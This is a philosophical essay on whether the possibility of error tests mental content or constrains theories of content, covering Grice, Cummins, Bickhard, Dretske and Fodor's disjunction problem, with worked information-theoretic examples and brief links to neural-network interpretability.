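# The misrepresentation condition: a test for mental content or a constraint on theories of content?

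## Content, error and the jobs the misrepresentation condition could do

Beliefs, perceptions and memories are about things, and they can be wrong about them. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state is about, for instance that a horse is present. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could represent it wrongly. This claim, the misrepresentation condition, comes from the debate over how a physical thing such as a brain can have thoughts about anything, and some researchers who study artificial neural networks have since adopted it. Some people who accept the condition want to use it to find out whether a particular state has content, or which content it has, while others want only to rule out bad theories of where content comes from.

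In a stock example, someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue meant to explain the philosophers' problem to people who study the insides of neural networks, tentatively credits the example to Jerry Fodor, who did much to shape the debate in the 1980s. Suppose that a certain group of neurons fires when the observer makes this mistake. The pattern of firing is the vehicle, the physical item that carries a content, and its content is that a horse is present. The correctness condition of that content is how the world must be for the state to be right, which in this case means that a horse must be outside. There is only a cow, so the state misrepresents, meaning that it occurs with a content the world does not satisfy.

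The error depends on both the world and the content. The same firing would have been correct if a horse had been in the field instead of the cow. It would also have been correct with the cow there if it had meant only that a large animal was present. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point with a belief about the weather, whose truth depends both on whether the day is sunny and on whether the belief is about sun rather than heat.

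The observer's head can be in the same state in the correct case and the mistaken one. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts this among the most puzzling facts about content. Whether a state is correct depends on things outside the organism, which seem to make no difference to how the brain processes the state. Yet psychologists use correctness and error to explain what people and animals do.

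### Smoke, spots and bus bells

Many things carry information about other things without being right or wrong about them. The usual way to show this comes from Grice (1957). *Meaning* distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". In what Grice called the natural sense, "x means that p" entails p, so a doctor who says that a patient's spots mean measles cannot add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in a different sense, which Grice called nonnatural, because one can add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake.

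Later writers often use smoke in place of spots. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example of smoke in an unspoiled forest, which means fire and can do so only if there is a fire. If the cloud above the trees came from a fog machine, it never meant fire. A walker who ran for help had a false belief, but nothing about the cloud was false. Thoughts are like the bus bell rather than the smoke, because a thought keeps its meaning when it is false. For example, the observer at the window was thinking of a horse even though no horse was there.

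However, philosophers of mind cannot simply adopt Grice's account of the bus bell. On that account, roughly, people mean something by a signal when they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. An intention is already a mental state with content, so the account presupposes what needs explaining. Many philosophers want a psychosemantic theory, one that states in non-mental terms what gives a mental state its content. The obvious materials for such a theory are causes and correlations, the same relations that connect smoke with fire. Error became central to the debate because it distinguishes having content from merely being a sign of something, and it is hard to explain with causes and correlations alone.

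Loosening the relation to a statistical one does not bring in error. In the statistical sense of information, smoke carries information about fire if seeing smoke makes fire more likely, and that can be true even though some smoke comes from fog machines. Such smoke is an exception to the correlation, but something further is needed to make an exception a mistake. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, compares a person with normal sight to a person who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to blame a visual system that misrepresents where things are. Yet the internal states of both people carry the same amount of information about what is in front of them, so measuring information alone would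 not reveal the error.

Error also matters for a more practical reason: it helps explain behaviour. In one of Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. If his estimate was fifteen minutes out, that helps explain why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train had left. In another, researchers can tell where a rat takes itself to be from the firing of certain cells in its hippocampus. If those cells misrepresent its position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach the food. In both cases the content of the mistaken state explains the particular way the behaviour fails, which a report that some neurons fired would not do.

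### Status and content determination

Someone who asks why the observer's neurons represent a horse may be asking either of two questions. The first is why the firing has any content at all, when so much else in the body has none. The second is why, given that the firing has content, the content is that a horse is present, rather than that a large animal is present or that a horse-shaped patch of dim light has reached the retina. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the first the representational status question and the second the content-determination question, and notes that philosophers have tended to concentrate on the second.

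The question of status is pressing because people use the word "representation" so loosely. On the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement because heart rate depends statistically on excitement. In much of machine learning, the activity in any hidden layer of a network (a layer between input and output) likewise counts as a "representation" of the input, whatever the rest of the network does with it. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey complains that in many places the word has come to mean little more than an inner state, or one that has some causal relevance. He observes that this usage makes it almost impossible even to imagine an account of the mind without representations, and that the claim that minds work by representing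 things is then no longer interesting.

In disputes about content determination, by contrast, the parties usually agree that there is a representation but disagree about what it represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. They add that if representing is just carrying information, the cell plausibly represents all three. Developmental psychologists have the same kind of dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely track their behavior.

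Shea notes that the distinction between the two questions is popular but declines to draw it, because an account of representational content has to answer both anyway. That seems a sensible way to build a theory, but it is less helpful for someone who has found that a state can be wrong and wants to know what that is evidence for.

Shea does insist on a further distinction, between what makes a state have a certain content and how anyone can tell which content it has. The same distinction applies to ordinary things. Being H₂O makes a liquid water, but most people recognise water by how it looks and tastes. A psychosemantic theory is about what makes a state have its content, while a test is a way of telling which content it has, and may or may not use the facts that, according to the theory, give the state its content.

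### Three jobs for one condition

The slogan that representation requires the possibility of error leaves open which of these matters it bears on. It could do at least three jobs. In schematic form, with R for a state and C for a content:

- Status test: R has a content at all only if R could occur in error.
- Content test: R has the content C, and not some rival content, only if R is wrong in those cases where C fails and the rival holds.
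- Adequacy condition: a theory of content is acceptable only if it leaves room for states to occur in error.

The status test sorts states into those that represent and those that don't. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan describes Fodor's robust notion of representation, which Fodor contrasts with "merely representing", as one that allows for misrepresentation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about working out how neural networks compute what they do, applies the idea to patterns of activations. It counts a pattern as a representation if it meets three criteria, one of which is that the pattern could misrepresent the property in question. A state that could never be wrong fails this test, but a state that passes may still fail another criterion. Some philosophers reject the test altogether. Yetman (2025), in *Representation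 in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature, and deliberately leaves out misrepresentation.

With the content test, one assumes that R represents something and uses its errors to find out what. In the cow case the rival contents might be "horse" and "horse or cow at night". They differ over the situation at the window, so the observer's state means "horse" only if it was wrong about the cow. A reader commenting beneath *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests checking this by looking at what the observer goes on to expect. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when somebody points a flashlight at the animal, they will turn out to be mistaken. If they think brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, perhaps their state meant "horse or cow at night" all along. Whether or not this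 proposal works, it uses error to settle the content of one particular state.

These two uses make up the diagnostic use of the condition, since both apply it to a given state to learn something about that state. The adequacy condition is a requirement on theories, and one can apply it without examining any particular state. Shea holds that any good theory of content must be able to account for misrepresentation. Philosophers who press the disjunction problem have this requirement in mind. If everything that causes a state belongs to its content, the cow at the window makes the state true and nobody is ever wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes a similar but stronger demand. She suggests it could turn out that nothing is coloured and that our experiences of colour mislead us in the same way every time. She considers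 it a serious problem for a family of theories that they have difficulty allowing for this possibility. She can make this objection without first establishing that colour experience is mistaken.

A definition of "fever" on which everybody always has a fever is bad. One can know this without taking anyone's temperature, and knowing it does not reveal who is ill. In much the same way, one can apply the adequacy condition to a theory without applying either of the two tests, and the result does not settle what the tests would show. The adequacy condition requires a theory to allow some states to be wrong, whereas the status test requires every state with a content to be capable of being wrong. Suppose a theory allows the observer's state to be wrong about the cow, and also assigns a content to a thought that cannot be false, such as the thought that some thinking is going on. The theory meets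 the adequacy condition, but by the status test this second thought has no content. So a philosopher can require theories to make room for error and still reject the status test. Only a stricter adequacy condition, on which an acceptable theory must make every contentful state fallible, would commit the philosopher to the status test. The objection to the crude causal theory does not need this stricter condition, because that theory leaves no room for error anywhere.

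The adequacy condition doesn't yield the content test either. On one theory, the observer's state means that a horse is present, and on another it means that a large animal is present. The state is wrong about the cow on the first theory but right on the second, where it would still be wrong if a haystack set it off some other night. Both theories leave room for error, so both satisfy the condition, even though they disagree about what the state means.

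Someone who accepts the status test does have a reason to accept the adequacy condition. If every state with a content could be wrong, and there are such states, then a theory on which no state could ever be wrong must be false. But accepting the adequacy condition still leaves one needing a separate argument for either test.

People who explain neural networks by what their activations represent need to know which of these uses they can rely on. Suppose a network's activation pattern for horses also appears when the input is a picture of a cow at night. A researcher has to decide whether the pattern stands for some mixture of horses and cows or whether the network has made a mistake, and a requirement on theories does not by itself decide that. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes the possibility of misrepresentation among three criteria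 for judging claims about what language models represent, and proposes ways to test for it by changing a model's activations.

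## Stating the condition precisely

Suppose the observer at the window looks out on a second night, sees a horse and takes it for a horse. This time their state is correct. Anyone who accepts the misrepresentation condition has to explain how this state could have been wrong, and some explanations require much more of the state than others.

### Tokens, types and kinds of possibility

The firing of the observer's neurons on the second night is a single event, which philosophers call a token. It belongs to a type, the pattern that recurs whenever those neurons fire in the same way. On a strict reading, the condition requires that this very firing could have occurred in front of a cow. On a looser reading, it requires only that some firing of the same type could. The strict reading raises the question of whether an event caused by a horse would still have been the same event if a cow had caused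 it, and it is hard to see why what neurons represent should depend on the answer. The looser reading avoids this question, but it assumes that all firings of a type have the same content. This is true of most examples in the debate, though not of a thought like "I am hungry", whose content varies with the thinker.

"Could" is ambiguous too. If it means that an error has actually occurred, then whether a state has content depends on luck. Someone who grew up among horses and never met anything that merely looked like one would have no thoughts about horses. If it means only that an error involves no contradiction, the condition has to require that the state could occur in error with its content unchanged. Otherwise smoke would seem to meet the condition, because smoke without fire involves no contradiction, even though such smoke doesn't mean fire.

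The condition can also require that error be physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature and the system's construction allow it. This reading suits brains and machines best, but by itself it excludes very little, because an experimenter with an electrode could make almost any neurons fire with no animal present. Such a firing would be an error only if it still meant that a horse was present, and facts about what can make the neurons fire do not settle that.

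In its 2021 revision, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses a conditional instead. If a representation covers all and only cats, then applying it to a dog would misrepresent the dog, at least in a context such as labelling what one sees. The conditional can be true even if nobody ever applies the representation to a dog. But its conclusion follows almost immediately from the supposition about what the representation covers, so the conditional doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what the representation means.

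### Content and target

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts from error and works back to representation. His example is a chess program in an endgame. To decide whether to move its king, the program looks a few moves ahead and needs to represent the position that would result. It instead describes a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the king move. The target is what the program needed to represent, which is the position that would really follow from those moves. The content is the stalemate position, because the description fits that position. Cummins defines error as using a representation whose content the target does not satisfy. Neither position is on the board at the time, so comparing the description with the current board would not reveal the error.

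Error is possible on this account only because different things fix a representation's content and its target. All tokens of a type share the same content, but each token's target depends on the job of the mechanism that produced it. For example, a program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, whose value its other routines treat as the present state of the board. A description of the stalemate would be an error there now, but it would be correct if the game reached that stalemate. Strictly, then, only the use of a representation on an occasion can be wrong, not the representation itself.

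It follows that error and falsehood can each occur without the other. In another of Cummins's examples, a student has learned that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone, and also that they are easier to recognise in words or pronounceable non-words than alone. The student has stored only the first statement, and gives it when an exam asks for the best description of the effect. The answer is wrong even though the statement is true. Conversely, someone who assumes a falsehood in order to refute it makes no error if that falsehood was the one to assume. The difference seldom matters in perception. The target of the observer's state is the animal that is outside, so when the state is in error in Cummins's sense, the world also does not satisfy its content.

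A later chapter of the same book, *More about Error*, distinguishes errors by whether the system had a correct option. In a forced error, the system applies an element of its representational scheme to a target that no element of the scheme represents. A cartographer with three colours who wants neighbouring countries to differ will, on some maps, have to colour two neighbours alike. In an unforced error, the scheme contains a correct element but the system uses another. A zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, whereas someone who has never heard of voles may have no correct option. A scheme can also be richer than its user can exploit. English grammar, for example, allows clauses inside clauses without limit, but human parsing breaks down at a depth of about three.

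Forced errors show that a state can be wrong in a situation where the system had no way to be right. The condition requires only that error be possible, not that the state ever be correct, so it is compatible with Mendelovici's suggestion that colour experience might mislead us every time. But calling an error forced assumes that the state has a particular meaning. The person who has never heard of voles might have a concept of mice and be wrong, or a broader concept that covers both animals and be right, and their lack of a better option doesn't settle which.

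### Errors that the system can detect

None of this requires that the observer could ever find out about the cow. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, thinks the usual condition is too weak for this reason. He requires that the representing system itself be able to detect the error, and calls this the criterion of system-detectable error.

He has two main arguments. One is that a representation has to be true or false for the system that has it, not merely for a designer or onlooker, and that nothing can be right for a system unless it could also be wrong for it. The other is that systems learn and pursue goals by correcting themselves, which they can do only if their errors affect them.

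Detecting an error seems to require comparing a representation with the world, and a system has no access to the world except through more representations. Bickhard's solution is for the system to check its own internal states. Something in a frog might indicate that flicking its tongue is now possible and will lead to a certain internal state. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter that state, the indication was wrong, and the failure occurs inside the frog, where it can affect what the frog does next. The check involves no further representation. But on this view the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly.

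Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, adopt Bickhard's demand and simulate a small network that meets it. A unit for salt can become active when the network "sees" something white. While the unit is active, tasting should go together with saltiness. One set of error units responds when an expected feature is missing, another when an unexpected one appears, and together they suppress the salt unit. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast this network with an ordinary image classifier, in which signals pass once from input to output. They argue that if such a classifier labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old", it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles.

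That argument assumes that the classifier's state means "wrinkled". If it meant "old", it would be wrong about the painted face whether or not the network could find out. The network's inability to notice the error supports the reading "wrinkled" only if a state can't mean "old" without the ability to notice errors, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Bickhard has a similar argument against theories on which content depends on evolutionary history. A frog knows nothing about its ancestors, so it could not use their history to work out that it has mistaken a pebble for a fly. He infers that the error exists only for an observer. This seems to confuse what makes a state wrong with how anyone can tell that it is wrong. A frog that spits out a pebble has responded to a failure without knowing what made it a failure. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* contrasts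 being wrong by an observer's standard with being wrong by a system's "own lights". One of its speakers says that an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat is wrong only because people want it to pick out cats. A standard set by the frog's own ancestry would be different because no observer chose it, even though the frog cannot consult it.

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski develop Bickhard's idea and trace part of it to Fodor. Fodor remarked that Macbeth sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger but can recover from the mistake, whereas a frog cannot tell flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that responding to a discrepancy is not enough. The Watt governor, a mechanical device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, responds when the engine runs too fast or too slow, but it does not check whether its own measure of the speed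 is accurate. A more advanced controller could keep track of accuracy to some extent by comparing two independent speed indicators. The earlier *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* describes such checks as a test of coherence that does not itself presuppose content. The checks are limited, because two indicators can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree something else has to settle which one is right.

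Bielecka's doctoral thesis, *Znaczenie pojęcia błędnych reprezentacji w teoriach reprezentacji umysłowych*, makes the ability to detect one's own errors a necessary condition of representing anything. *Representationalism and Rationality* also gives this ability a more modest role, as evidence about which contents a system's states have. The philosopher Donald Davidson required more than Bickhard does, holding that a creature truly errs only if it recognises its error. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite Tyler Burge's complaint that Davidson's related view, that animals without language have no representations, over-intellectualises representation.

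Bickhard's version avoids most of that complaint, since a frog can register a failed expectation without having any thoughts about error. His requirement that errors be "potentially" detectable is less clear. An observer who never hears about the cow was still wrong about it, so the system need not actually detect the error. But if "potentially" covers abilities that the system would have with better senses or more time, the requirement excludes hardly anything.

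I find the argument from learning persuasive, but only for errors that a system can correct. Those errors must make a difference to the system, but it may well make others that it can't correct.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, applies the stronger demand more narrowly. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and counts a state as the relevant kind only if the system's own organisation registers the state's failures, so that they are not just mismatches judged by an observer. Wu does not offer this as a universal definition and accepts that weaker notions of representation may be legitimate elsewhere. That restriction seems right, because system-detectable error picks out an important class of representations, those that a system can correct for itself, but a state outside the class may still have content.

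### Contents that cannot be false

The usual slogan applies to every state that represents, and a few contents seem to be counterexamples. An earlier version of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a representation with the content "something or nothing", which is accurate whatever is outside the window. The belief that seven plus five is twelve cannot be false either, because its content is true in every possible situation. The content of "I exist", by contrast, could have been false, since the thinker might never have been born, but nobody can think it falsely.

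A defender of the slogan could deny that these states have any content. But the thought that seven plus five is thirteen is false, so it has content, and it seems to consist of the same kinds of concepts as the thought that seven plus five is twelve. It would be strange if only the false thought had content.

Cummins's distinction suggests another defence, but one that changes the condition. A student who needs the sum of seven and six but retrieves the truth that seven plus five is twelve has used that truth in error. Similarly, "I exist" misses its target if the thinker needed to represent that Scrooge exists, unless the thinker is Scrooge. But the student's thought is still true, so it isn't a misrepresentation in the sense in which the observer misrepresents the cow. The defence also doesn't help with "something or nothing" when the target is simply the scene outside, because every scene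 satisfies that content.

I think the exceptions refute the slogan, and that its defenders should restrict it. The exemption has to depend on the content alone. If the condition instead applied only to states that could occur while their content was false, it would rule nothing out, because such states can misrepresent by definition. Now take a state that could never occur without a fire. The content "a fire is burning" is not exempt, because it is neither true in every possible situation nor true whenever somebody thinks it. The restricted condition therefore still counts against the claim that the state means that a fire is burning.

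The alternative is to apply the condition to systems of states. Someone who believes that seven plus five is twelve can get other sums wrong, and someone who thinks "I exist" can also think, falsely, "I am rich". Thoughts that cannot be false are therefore not counterexamples to this version, but we can infer little from it about any one state. For example, the fact that a person has false beliefs does not show that their heart rate has content.

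An omniscient mind would be an exception to both versions, because it could think about horses without ever being wrong. Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that no natural rational being is omniscient, so a defender can exclude this case by limiting the condition to natural systems and the machines they build.

### Failures that are not misrepresentations

The observer who falls asleep before the cow arrives does not misrepresent it, because they do not represent it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes the same distinction for scientific models. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was inaccurate, which makes it "a misrepresentation but not a non-representation". Philosophers disagree about whether models of the ether represent anything, since the ether does not exist.

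In *James Nguyen and Roman Frigg*, a review of their book on scientific representation, Wright (2024) points out that the two philosophers word their requirement about misrepresentation in several ways. In one wording, only a representation can be a misrepresentation. This is easy to accept, but it is the converse of the misrepresentation condition and gives no reason to think that every representation could be wrong. Wright also asks whether something could be so inaccurate that it no longer represents its target, much as an ill-formed formula is not a formula. If so, a state can be only so wrong and still keep its content.

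A part can also malfunction without anything being false. A pineal gland that stops releasing melatonin is not mistaken about anything. Bickhard gives the example of a poison molecule that mimics a chemical transmitter, docks on a cell and triggers the activity the transmitter would have. Something has gone wrong for the cell, but he sees no reason to say that it has misrepresented its surroundings.

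Misrepresentation does not require malfunction either. In an example from Bielecka and Miłkowski, a student, Alice, waits for the 9:05 bus she remembers, unaware that the service ended the day before. Her memory is working properly, but she is wrong about the bus. An error need not do much harm. Cummins notes that a field mouse loses less by mistaking a crow for a hawk than a hawk for a crow, so a quick system that raises many false alarms may serve it better than a slower, more accurate one.

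Desires and commands have contents, but they do not represent how things are. A desire for chocolate can go unsatisfied, and an instruction to raise an arm can go unexecuted, without being mistaken. It is clearer to limit the condition to states that represent how things are, and to say separately that desires and commands can go unfulfilled, than to stretch "misrepresent" to cover these failures. The same limit explains why *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions labelling. Using one's representation of cats in the presence of a dog is an error if one is labelling the dog, but not if one is wishing for a cat.

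### A weak wording and a strong wording

These choices leave two versions of the condition. Both apply to states that represent things as being a certain way, and in both "could" means "physically possible for the system as it stands".

- **Weak wording:** a system represents only if at least one of its states could occur, with its content unchanged, when the world does not satisfy that content.
- **Strong wording:** a state has a given content only if a state of the same type could occur in the same system, with that content unchanged, when the content is false. Contents that are necessarily true, or true whenever anyone thinks them, are exempt.

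Neither wording requires the system to detect its errors. Suppose an animal has fallible vision and also a cell that, by the laws of nature, can become active only when a fire is burning. The animal meets the weak wording because of its vision, but that leaves open whether the cell's activity represents anything. Under the strong wording, the cell's activity does not represent that a fire is burning. Only the strong wording can serve as a test of a particular state, which is how Harding uses the condition.

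## Judging a theory of content by whether it allows error

To apply the adequacy condition to a theory, we suppose that something outside a state's content has caused the state, then use the theory's account of what gives the state its content to work out whether that content stays the same. If it does, the state is false and the theory allows for error, but if the content expands to include the new cause, the state is true and there is no error.

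### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

On the crude causal theory, which *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses as a starting point, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. If the observer's state R means that a horse is present, then horses cause every occurrence of R. But the cow at the window caused one, so R did not mean that a horse was present, and the nearest content the theory permits is "horse or cow at night". The same argument applies to any state and any content, because a false occurrence of R would need a cause outside R's content, and the theory requires the content to cover every cause. The theory fails because it makes error impossible.

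This is the disjunction problem. Fodor gave it its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), which discusses causal theories that Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske had developed at the University of Wisconsin. Fodor calls an occurrence of R "wild" if something other than what R represents causes it. Causal theorists want to count wild occurrences as the errors. But R correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse", so if the best correlation settles the content, R represents horses or cows at night, and an occurrence caused by a cow at night isn't wild. Fodor wanted to make the awkward consequences of causal theories explicit, not to refute the theories, which he considered the best hope for explaining how thoughts represent anything.

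The problem arises even if the observer has never met a cow at night. As Fodor reads him, Dretske counted whatever would cause a state, along with whatever has caused it. Dretske discussed someone whose planet has both H₂O and another liquid, XYZ, and who learns the concept of water from samples of only one of them. On Dretske's view, when this person believes that something is water, they believe that it is either H₂O or XYZ.

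Replacing causes with information does not help either, if information requires certainty. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder 2009) gives the example of a thermometer whose column stands at the mark for 10°C. Because the glass could have a hole, the column's height guarantees only that either the glass is intact and the temperature is 10°C, or there is a small hole and the temperature is a little higher, and so on for everything else that could interfere. On this view, a leaking thermometer would be correct, because its leak is one of the alternatives.

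### Choosing the best correlation

A natural repair is to loosen the connection, so that R can mean "horse" even though horses don't cause every R. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated. An invented record of 1,000 encounters shows why, and where the difficulty returns.

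| What the observer meets | Encounters | R occurs | R does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Cow at night | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Cow by day | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |

R occurs in 52% of all encounters but in 96% of encounters with horses, so it correlates positively with horses. If R means "horse", 40 of its 520 occurrences are false. But R also occurs in about 95% of encounters with a horse or a cow at night, and if it means "horse or cow at night", none of the 520 is false. Positive correlation alone gives R both contents, so the theory needs a rule for choosing between them.

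One rule is to choose the content about which R carries the most information. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about whether R occurs goes away once one knows whether the content holds. When R has probability p of occurring, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Before one knows anything about the animal, the uncertainty is h(0.52) = 0.999 bits. The two contents remove different amounts of it:

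- **"Horse".** Half the animals are horses. R occurs with 96% of them and with 8% of the cows (40 out of 500). The uncertainty that remains is 0.5 × h(0.96) + 0.5 × h(0.08) = 0.5 × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.402 = 0.322. So R carries 0.999 − 0.322 = 0.677, or about 0.68 bits.
- **"Horse or cow at night".** These make up 55% of the animals, and R occurs with 520 of the 550. It never occurs with the rest. The uncertainty that remains is 0.55 × h(520/550) + 0.45 × h(0) = 0.55 × 0.305 + 0 = 0.168. So R carries 0.999 − 0.168 = 0.831, or about 0.83 bits.

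The rule selects the disjunction, and 40 mistakes about cows become 40 correct uses.

However, the rule still allows some error. If only 19 of the 50 night cows had set off R, "horse" would have carried slightly more information than the disjunction (0.762 bits against 0.755), and those 19 occurrences would have been false. With 20 cows, the disjunction would have carried more, and none of the occurrences would have been false. So the theory allows error but still has the absurd result that an observer whose night vision got slightly worse could go from 19 mistakes to none.

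In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher (2001) defends a theory of this family, on which a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. He argues that this solves the problem of misrepresentation. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarise the theory as requiring that R carry more mutual information about what it represents than about any other entity. Whether the invented record counts against Usher depends on how one measures the information and on whether "horse or cow at night" picks out an entity.

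Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes, explicitly excludes such disjunctions. The theory covers only terms for natural kinds, and it holds that a mental term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. In the record, horses cause R 96% of the time and cows 8% of the time, so R means "horse" and applying it to the cows at night is again an error. This result depends on the restriction to natural kinds. Suppose that 200 of the horses stood close by in good light and all of them set off R. Without the restriction, "horse close by in good light" would beat "horse" by 100% to 96%, and R would be false of a horse in the distance. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. Even with the restriction, the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" could set off a child's thought of a pig more dependably than pigs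 do, so the thought might turn out to refer to the question.

The difficulty seems to be general. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) considered 8 basic theories that use only probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some of these theories handle the disjunction problem and others handle the distality problem, but none handles both. The distality problem is to explain why R means "horse" rather than something closer to the observer, such as "horse-shaped image on the retina". Philosophers have still kept proposing new measures, including "greatest surprise reduction" in Weissglass's *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (2020).

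### Learning periods and normal conditions

Dretske's early answer was to let only some causes of R affect its content. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, he described a learning period in which a teacher makes sure that the learner gets good signals. R comes to respond to horses during this period, and that fixes its content. Afterwards, poor signals can set off R too, which produces, in a phrase that Fodor quotes, "a token of a structure with a false content". If a child who learned from horses in daylight later meets a cow at night and the cow sets off R, the child is mistaken, because R's content was already fixed.

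Fodor doubts that there is a moment when learning ends and serious use begins, and he points out that on this proposal innate information could never be false. His main objection is that a cow wandering past one night during the lessons would have set off R too. Merely possible causes count under Dretske's theory, so the lessons connected R with "horse or cow at night" from the start. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then the content of R depends on what the teacher intended, which brings back the circularity in Grice's account of the bus bell.

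A theorist can escape the main objection by counting only the causes that actually operated. Ryder attributes such a view to Jesse Prinz. On this view, someone who acquired a concept from Monarch butterflies has a concept of Monarchs, even if the similar-looking Viceroys would have triggered it just as well. This gets the cow case right. But good light was also present at every lesson, so the theory needs something else to exclude it from the content.

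Stampe tried to exclude the unwanted causes by appealing to normal conditions. If the weather is normal, a tree adds one ring each year, so the rings represent the tree's age. Suppose wood-boring insects produce what looks like an extra ring. Fodor asks why that ring should misrepresent the tree's age when it could just as well represent the work of the insects. What rings represent in normal conditions doesn't settle what they represent in abnormal ones. If rings had a purpose, such as serving as nature's calendar, that might settle the matter, because an abnormal ring would then be a failure to do the same job. In 1984 Fodor thought natural purposes were the most promising way to explain error, though he later sharply criticized theories that rely on them.

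### The function of indicating, and the bacteria

Dretske also turned to functions. In his terms, R indicates that an F is present only if an F is present and R makes this certain, given suitable background conditions. So nothing can indicate falsely. But a thing can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it, as a broken fuel gauge fails to indicate how much petrol is left. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In an organism, this function comes from natural selection or learning. A state can keep its function even when it fails to perform it, so it can have false content.

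Dretske then looked for a simple natural example of a mistake, and found it hard to be sure of one. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of ocean bacteria that need surroundings without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, respond to magnetic north and so direct them down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is. But it is equally reasonable to say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and they did that perfectly.

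Both descriptions allow for error. A bacterium whose magnetosomes had formed backwards would misrepresent even the local magnetic field. But Dretske's theory does not determine whether a healthy bacterium beside a bar magnet is mistaken.

Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearby signals then covers them all, so the distant thing is the only remaining candidate for what the creature's internal state has the function of indicating. Just adding a light sensor to the bacterium isn't enough, because its internal state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". The requirement implies that creatures can't misrepresent without learning, which seems wrong for innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it. One successor to the idea is Schulte's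 proposal that perception represents distant objects by means of constancy mechanisms, such as the one that keeps an object's apparent size steady while its image on the retina shrinks. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this proposal is a narrower version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it.

### Asymmetric dependence

By 1987 Fodor had a theory that makes no use of functions. It compares the causal laws that connect R with things in the world. R means "horse" if three conditions hold:

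1. It is a law that horses cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, it does so only because horses do, while horses would cause R even if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

Night cows cause the observer's R because they look like horses, which also cause it. If horses could no longer cause R, neither could night cows. But if the observer carried a flashlight and cows stopped causing R, horses would still cause it. So R means "horse", and the cow at the window was a mistake. This holds however often the mistake happens, which avoids the trouble with counting correlations. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food.

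One objection is that a well-placed electrode could cause R even if horses did not. The second condition then fails, and the theory no longer gives R a content. Fodor replies that his conditions are only sufficient, so R may get its content in some other way. But an electrode could produce almost any brain state, so the theory might apply to hardly any of them.

It is also not obvious why the dependence should hold, since the firing of some neurons is a chemical event and cows might be able to cause it whether or not horses can. One answer is that R means "horse" and the observer takes the cow for a horse. As *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes, this uses the content to explain the dependence, when the theory was supposed to use the dependence to explain the content. Another answer is that horses and night cows look alike. But then the power of horses to cause R also depends on their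 look, and R might mean "horse-like appearance" instead of "horse".

### Producers, consumers and responses

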